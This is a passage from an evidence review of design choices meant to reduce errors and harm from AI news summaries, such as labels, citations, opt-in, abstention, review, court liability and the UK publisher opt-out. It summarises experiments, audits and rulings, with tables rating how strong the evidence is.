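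Asking people whether they saw a label may not be a reliable way to find out whether they noticed it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, 97.8% of participants who were shown an AI label remembered it, but so did 29.5% of the control group, who were shown none. Nearly all of them knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they may have assumed there was a label. The experiment also found that telling people the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its influence. Unlike a plain AI label, that disclosure tells people what to watch for. It would be awkward to adapt for faulty alerts, though, because those errors are unintentional.

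### Links that reassure

Links to sources are supposed to let people check an answer, but they may also make it look better supported than it is. Li and Aral's *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) tested this with 4,927 Americans in March and April 2024, shortly before Google released AI Overviews to the general public. Participants read Google's AI answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, and rated each answer for accuracy, completeness and similar qualities. Different groups saw the same text with different features around it, and the table compares these versions with a plain AI answer without links.

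| Feature | Effect on trust | Effect on time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Links to sources | Higher | More |
| Colors marking uncertain claims | Lower | Less |
| An explanation of how the AI works | No change on average | No clear change |
| Share of users who found the answer helpful | Higher with good ratings than with bad ones | No clear change |

Links raised trust just as much when some were broken, irrelevant or invented. Li and Aral call this a "veneer of rigor", and it is what one would expect if most people never opened the links. The test was fairly mild, though, because in seven of the nine answers the researchers replaced only one link with a bad one, so a participant could open another and find a genuine source. In the other two, Google's original links already included invented ones, which the researchers left unchanged. An answer with only bad links might have been trusted less.

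People also clicked more when the answer had links, partly because the plain answer had no sources to open. The extra time is better evidence that some people used the links. But participants who trusted the AI more clicked more and spent less time on the answers, which doesn't suggest careful checking.

The colored marks came closest to warning readers about particular claims. Orange meant that Google had found conflicting content or none, and some versions also marked well-supported claims in green. Trust fell with or without the green marks. People also spent less time on the answer, so the warning seems to have made them give up on it more than investigate it. Such marks would also be hard to use on parts of a one-line summary on a phone.

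The experiment included one test of an AI label. Participants who saw the same text presented as an ordinary search result said they would be more willing to share it than those who saw the AI label. They also reported more trust, but that difference was not significant under a stricter statistical check. These results fit the small effects of labels in the news experiments.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, gave participants a chatbot's answers with no citations, one or five, and some of the citations were random. Citations raised trust even when they were random. Participants who opened the citations trusted the answers less. They may have noticed that a random citation was useless, but because participants chose whether to look, those with doubts may simply have been more likely to check.

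In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, by contrast, people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked links more often. Neither result shows that adding a link makes the average reader more careful. Notification summaries don't list sources, so links matter less there, but the publisher's name and icon may similarly reassure readers without giving them anything to check.

### Does the publisher get the blame?

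A search of recent preprints found no experiment that measured how much readers blame a publisher when an AI summary misquotes it. In the BBC's survey, people only predicted their reactions. The closest experimental measure is from Prajod and colleagues, whose participants rated their trust in a fictional news outlet after each session. The average was 9.9 out of 15 without disclosures, 10.3 with one-line disclosures and 9.9 with detailed ones. But the outlet had chosen to use AI in its own articles, and the researchers planted no errors for readers to blame it for.

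Researchers could easily test whether a footer naming the phone's maker changes what readers believe and whom they blame. They could show people a lock screen for two seconds, with a false summary under a real publisher's name, and include the footer for half of them. They would then ask what had happened in the news, reveal the error and ask who was responsible. The footer might not change what people believe but still shift blame from the publisher to the right company, an effect that none of the experiments on labels could have detected. If half of the people without the footer blamed the publisher, about 385 people in each group, or 770 in total, would usually be enough to detect a fall to 40% among those who saw it. Li and Aral's experiment was more than six times that size.

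## Which design choices reduced harm

A product change can make errors in AI news summaries less common, show the remaining errors to fewer people, or limit the damage to publishers whose reporting is misrepresented. A change may have only some of these effects. When Apple suspended summaries for news apps in early 2025, it stopped false summaries from appearing under the BBC's name, but its model became no more accurate. The footer that now names Apple Intelligence may lead readers to blame Apple rather than the publisher for errors, but it doesn't prevent those errors.

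Companies rarely change one thing at a time, so it is often hard to tell which change produced an improvement. In Oumi's test, AI Overviews became more accurate between October 2025 and February 2026, probably because Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. If Google had also redesigned its links that winter, someone might have credited the redesign instead.

### Labels and opt-in

A provenance label, which Apple, X and NRK all use, is meant to make readers more careful with AI-written text and show them who is responsible for its mistakes. It can't make errors rarer, because it doesn't change the summary. In Altay and Gilardi's experiments, labels made readers slightly more doubtful of headlines but no better at spotting false ones. For a phone alert, the more useful effect would be to keep readers from blaming the publisher, but researchers don't seem to have tested that. Apple also revised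 its summary feature before restoring it for news, so a fall in complaints since then wouldn't show that its label worked.

Opt-in designs show summaries only to people who ask for them. iPhone owners choose which apps to include, browsers summarize an article on request, and NRK hides most of each summary until the reader opens it. By NRK's figures, an error in the hidden part would have appeared in at most three of every ten visits.

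Making AI summaries opt-in probably reduces harm by less than it reduces the audience. The surveys of chatbot users found that people who choose an AI feature tend to trust it more, so opt-in may mainly keep errors away from the readers who were least likely to believe them.

### Restricting sources and adding citations

Restricting sources keeps rumors and jokes out of the material a model summarizes. Google limited satire and some user posts in May 2024, after its AI Overviews included advice to put glue on pizza and eat rocks. It gave no error rates from before and after the change, and it has since upgraded the model, so later audits can't isolate the effect of the restrictions.

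Restricting an assistant to a narrow set of sources can also cause errors. In the broadcasters' 2025 study, Georgia's public broadcaster asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it on the broadcaster's website and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists this as a failure of logic. The answer also attributed to the broadcaster a denial it had not made.

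Citations are meant to let readers check what the model wrote. The toolkit emphasizes them because no editor reads an assistant's answer before the user does. Of the 38 kinds of failure it lists, 14 concern sources. It recommends that an answer support its key claims with relevant sources that are easy to open, quote people word for word, separate opinion from fact and convey how certain each statement is. These are standards to aim for, and the toolkit doesn't test whether better sourcing makes answers more accurate.

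In a large test on health questions, it didn't. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 questions in mid-September 2026 and got an AI Overview for 96% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection in which doctors wrote a marking scheme for each question. A scheme might award seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or deduct eight for recommending a double dose of a blood thinner. GPT-4.1 applied the schemes, and a classifier from Oumi judged whether the cited pages supported each statement.

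The overviews earned 39% of the available points for accuracy and completeness. After a correction for the classifier's strictness, an estimated 57% of cited statements had support in a cited page. Overviews with better support scored no higher than the others, with a correlation near zero (0.01). The 320 overviews without citations scored 40%, about the same as those with them. The quality of the cited pages also had little relationship to the overviews' scores, with a correlation of 0.10 for one set of credibility criteria and −0.05 for another.

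Part of the explanation is probably that the score measures whether links support what an answer says, not whether the answer leaves anything out. Omissions accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and an answer can lack a necessary warning even when a link supports every sentence in it. The classifier also disagreed with people on 19 of 100 statements, which would make a weak relationship harder to detect. Agnoli and colleagues found a very weak relationship (0.06) among the shorter questions. They suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training, or write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

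News may well be different, because a model can learn from its training that antibiotics don't work on viruses, but not that a bridge closed this morning. An answer about a new event may be right only if it draws on a page that supports the claim, so the comparison would be worth repeating with news questions. Citations have another drawback, whatever the subject, because few people open them and they can raise trust even when some are broken or invented.

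### Withholding summaries

A product can keep errors from readers by showing no summary, as Google said in 2024 that it aimed to do for hard news. In spring 2026, AI Overviews appeared a little over half as often for trending political searches as for trending searches in general. This lower rate means fewer people see errors about politics than otherwise might, but it may also be partly because political searches are less often worded as questions.

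States United's tests of voting information come closest to a before-and-after comparison. The factual errors in Google's answers disappeared by early 2026, when Google had begun to replace many answers with a list of links. Abstaining in this way may have reduced the errors, but ChatGPT's errors disappeared over the same months while it continued to write full answers. Whatever improved ChatGPT could have improved Google's answers too.

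The companies have a reasonable case against withholding summaries too often. Someone who gets no summary may read nothing, and the toolkit counts refusing a legitimate news question as a failure. Most people who use AI for news say they do so because it is faster and easier, and in Karell and colleagues' experiments readers learned more history from AI summaries than from texts by experts. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* adds that its AI features have made people more satisfied with Search, that people now search more often, and that AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. But Google gives no figures for satisfaction, and the number of users is weak evidence of it because the overviews appear by default.

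Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of removing AI Overviews from Google searches. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who agreed to keep a Chrome extension installed for two weeks. For 374 participants, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or weren't sure. The two groups searched about equally often, and at the end they gave similar ratings for how easily they had found information and how good the results were.

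This paper is better evidence than Google's statement, and it suggests that people lose little when an overview is missing. But it is a preliminary draft, and it covers all kinds of desktop searches, not just news. A general rating after two weeks could also miss a few seconds saved on each search, which may matter more to phone users.

The extension sent the remaining 295 participants to AI Mode for every search. They dropped out much faster than the others, and some installed other extensions to avoid the redirect. So many left that their results are only exploratory, but they seem to have minded being made to use AI more than the others minded losing it.

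### Review by editors and by other models

Human review lets an editor catch errors before publication. Bergens Tidende, which reviews every summary, knows of no critical mistake that reached readers, while Politico and The Washington Post published unreviewed output with serious errors. This suggests that review helps, but the Post also gave its model a harder task, writing a whole podcast script instead of shortening one finished story. Review can also fail, as it did at the Sacramento Bee.

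Xie and Ni (2026), in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization*, tested an automatic system that checks news summaries against several sources. A language model picks out up to ten factual claims from a summary. For each claim, the system collects the first 2,000 characters of the original article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. Two models from different companies then rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If their average rating is above 0.5, the first model rewrites only the faulty words. The system repeats the process up to three times.

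The August 2026 test used 100 news summaries, of which 43 were faithful and 57 contained a small planted error, such as a wrong name or number. An AI grader rated their factuality at 81 out of 100 before the check and 82 after. The faithful summaries stayed at 99, so the system did not damage them. The faulty ones rose only from 67 to 69. If a repaired summary scores as well as a faithful one, a gain of two points out of a possible 32 means the system repaired about one in 16, or three or four of the 57.

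The system's rule for making a change is strict, which may explain why it corrected so few errors. If one model is certain that a claim is false and the other is certain that it is true, their scores average 0.5 and the system leaves the claim unchanged. Xie and Ni present this caution as a strength, and a checker that spoiled good summaries would be worse than none. But when they used a different model to do the rewriting, the system didn't change a single summary.

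Three raters with graduate training in journalism or a related field also scored 50 examples without knowing which version was which. The average rating for factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5. An increase that large is hard to reconcile with so few edits. If the system changed three or four summaries in every hundred, a sample of 50 would contain about two edited summaries. Even if both went from the worst rating to the best, the average would rise by only 0.16. Either the sample had unusually many edited summaries, or the raters gave different scores to identical texts. The automatic scores are probably the better guide, and they show almost no improvement.

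The check took about a minute per summary. A newsroom could accept that, but it would delay breaking news alerts, and in the first minutes of a story there may be nothing on Wikipedia or elsewhere to compare the summary with.

### Corrections and the Munich ruling

When people who notice an error have a way to get it removed, fewer others see it. Bloomberg adds a note to the story when it makes a correction. Chatbots' answers sometimes improve when better reporting appears. Full Fact saw this after it published its fact checks, although some models kept repeating the error.

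A complaint to the company may achieve much less. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that an AI Overview confused two publishing companies in Munich with other firms and linked them to fraud. The companies sent Google a cease-and-desist letter early in 2026, but Google did not correct the text (ASIS International, 2026). They went to court, and the Regional Court of Munich I granted an injunction on May 28, according to TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026).

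The court rejected Google's arguments that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor, a reporter for Deutsche Welle, writes that the judges considered the overview "a self-contained statement" that readers could understand without the links, and found nothing in it to suggest it was unreliable. According to PC Gamer's *Google claims most users know information generated with AI should not be blindly trusted*, the judges also reasoned that the overview's claims are Google's own because only Google influences the AI and its algorithms.

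Pew's browsing records support the court on the first point because they show that people hardly ever clicked a cited source. Even a reader who opened the links in this case would have had to notice that the pages described different companies.

*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) welcomes the ruling as the accountability such products need. Liability gives Google a financial reason to prevent errors and answer complaints, but it could also lead Google to withhold accurate overviews about companies and people to be safe.

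The ruling came from preliminary proceedings under German law, and Google said it would appeal. A spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in quality and that the vast majority of the answers are accurate. The Munich companies sued over a false claim about themselves, so the case doesn't settle what a newspaper could demand when an overview misquotes its reporting about somebody else.

### Publisher control in the UK

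Publisher control lets an outlet keep its articles out of AI summaries. For a long time, blocking Google's AI features also reduced a site's visibility in ordinary search, a complaint described in PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle*. On June 3, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered Google to separate AI blocking from search visibility. It could do so because it had designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search in October 2025.

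The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives Google three main duties:

- It must let publishers withhold their content from its AI features and AI training, without ranking them lower in ordinary results.
- It must explain how it uses their content and give them figures on how people engage with it in AI features.
- It must take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach the original.

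Most of this took effect after six months, on December 3, 2026. Google has until March 3, 2027, to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers in Search. It must report on its compliance every six months in the first year.

Google introduced the opt-out quickly. It began testing a switch with some British sites on the day of the order and had opened it to all websites worldwide by August 31, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). It was slower to give publishers figures. Its new reports in June showed how often publishers' pages appeared in AI features but not how often people clicked on them, Search Engine Journal noted. On December 5, two days after the deadline, it was still unclear whether Google had added click data.

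Google had objected to several parts of the plan. It argued that it already had good reasons to attribute content, that a strict duty might force it to show dozens of irrelevant sources, and that publishing measures of factual accuracy would reveal sensitive information to competitors. The CMA kept the attribution duty but dropped the accuracy figures, partly because only Google would have had to publish them. It also decided against a special complaints process for misattribution, which it thought would be too burdensome for an index of billions of websites. Publishers can instead use the thumbs-down button or withdraw the affected content.

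Withdrawing a site's content from AI features is a slow remedy for news. Google's help page *Search generative AI control* says the content generally takes a few days to disappear, and by then most people interested in the story will have moved on. The page also says that similar content from other sites may still appear, so an overview could repeat the same mistake without linking to the publisher. It could presumably even name the publisher if another site had quoted it.

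Without accuracy figures, it will be hard to tell whether attribution improves. The CMA may judge this by the number of links in AI answers and by evidence of users' trust. Neither shows whether the linked articles support the overview, and trust can rise even when they don't.

It is also doubtful whether a publisher gains by opting out alone. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, hiding the overviews raised clicks on ordinary results from 0.38 to 0.61 per affected search, but the experiment removed the whole overview. If one newspaper opts out, the overview stays at the top of the page with links to the newspaper's competitors, so the newspaper may lose the few visits the overview was sending it. Publishers would gain most by opting out together, yet each has a reason to stay while the others do, a problem Digiday describes in *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely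 use*.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table, "measured" means someone directly tested whether the design choice was associated with a better result, even if the answer was no. "Suggestive" means the evidence points in one direction but has another plausible explanation, and "absent" means there seem to be no results yet. A dash marks an effect the choice could have only indirectly, such as less harm to a publisher because there are fewer errors.

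| Design choice | Fewer errors | Fewer people seeing them | Less damage to a misquoted publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance labels | – | – | Absent: experiments tested belief, not blame |
| Opt-in | – | Suggestive: at most 30% of NRK page views included opening the summary | – |
| Restricting sources | Suggestive: removes some rumors and satire, but not bad wording | – | – |
| Abstention | Suggestive: Google's voting errors vanished, but so did ChatGPT's | Suggestive: fewer overviews on politics | – |
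| Links and citations | Measured: no link with accuracy on health questions | – | Absent |
| Human review | Suggestive: editors fix many drafts, but the tasks differ | – | – |
| Automatic cross-checking | Measured: repaired perhaps one planted error in 16 | – | – |
| Correction routes | – | Suggestive: some chatbots improved after a published fact check | Absent |
| Publisher control | – | Absent: other sites can fill the gap | Absent: the UK rule is too new |

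Publishers could soon test the effects of Google's AI features themselves. Once Google offers control over individual pages, a newspaper could withhold a random half of its articles from these features. After a few months, it could compare visits to the two halves. It could also search for the stories to see how often Google's answers misstated them or credited the paper with something it hadn't reported.
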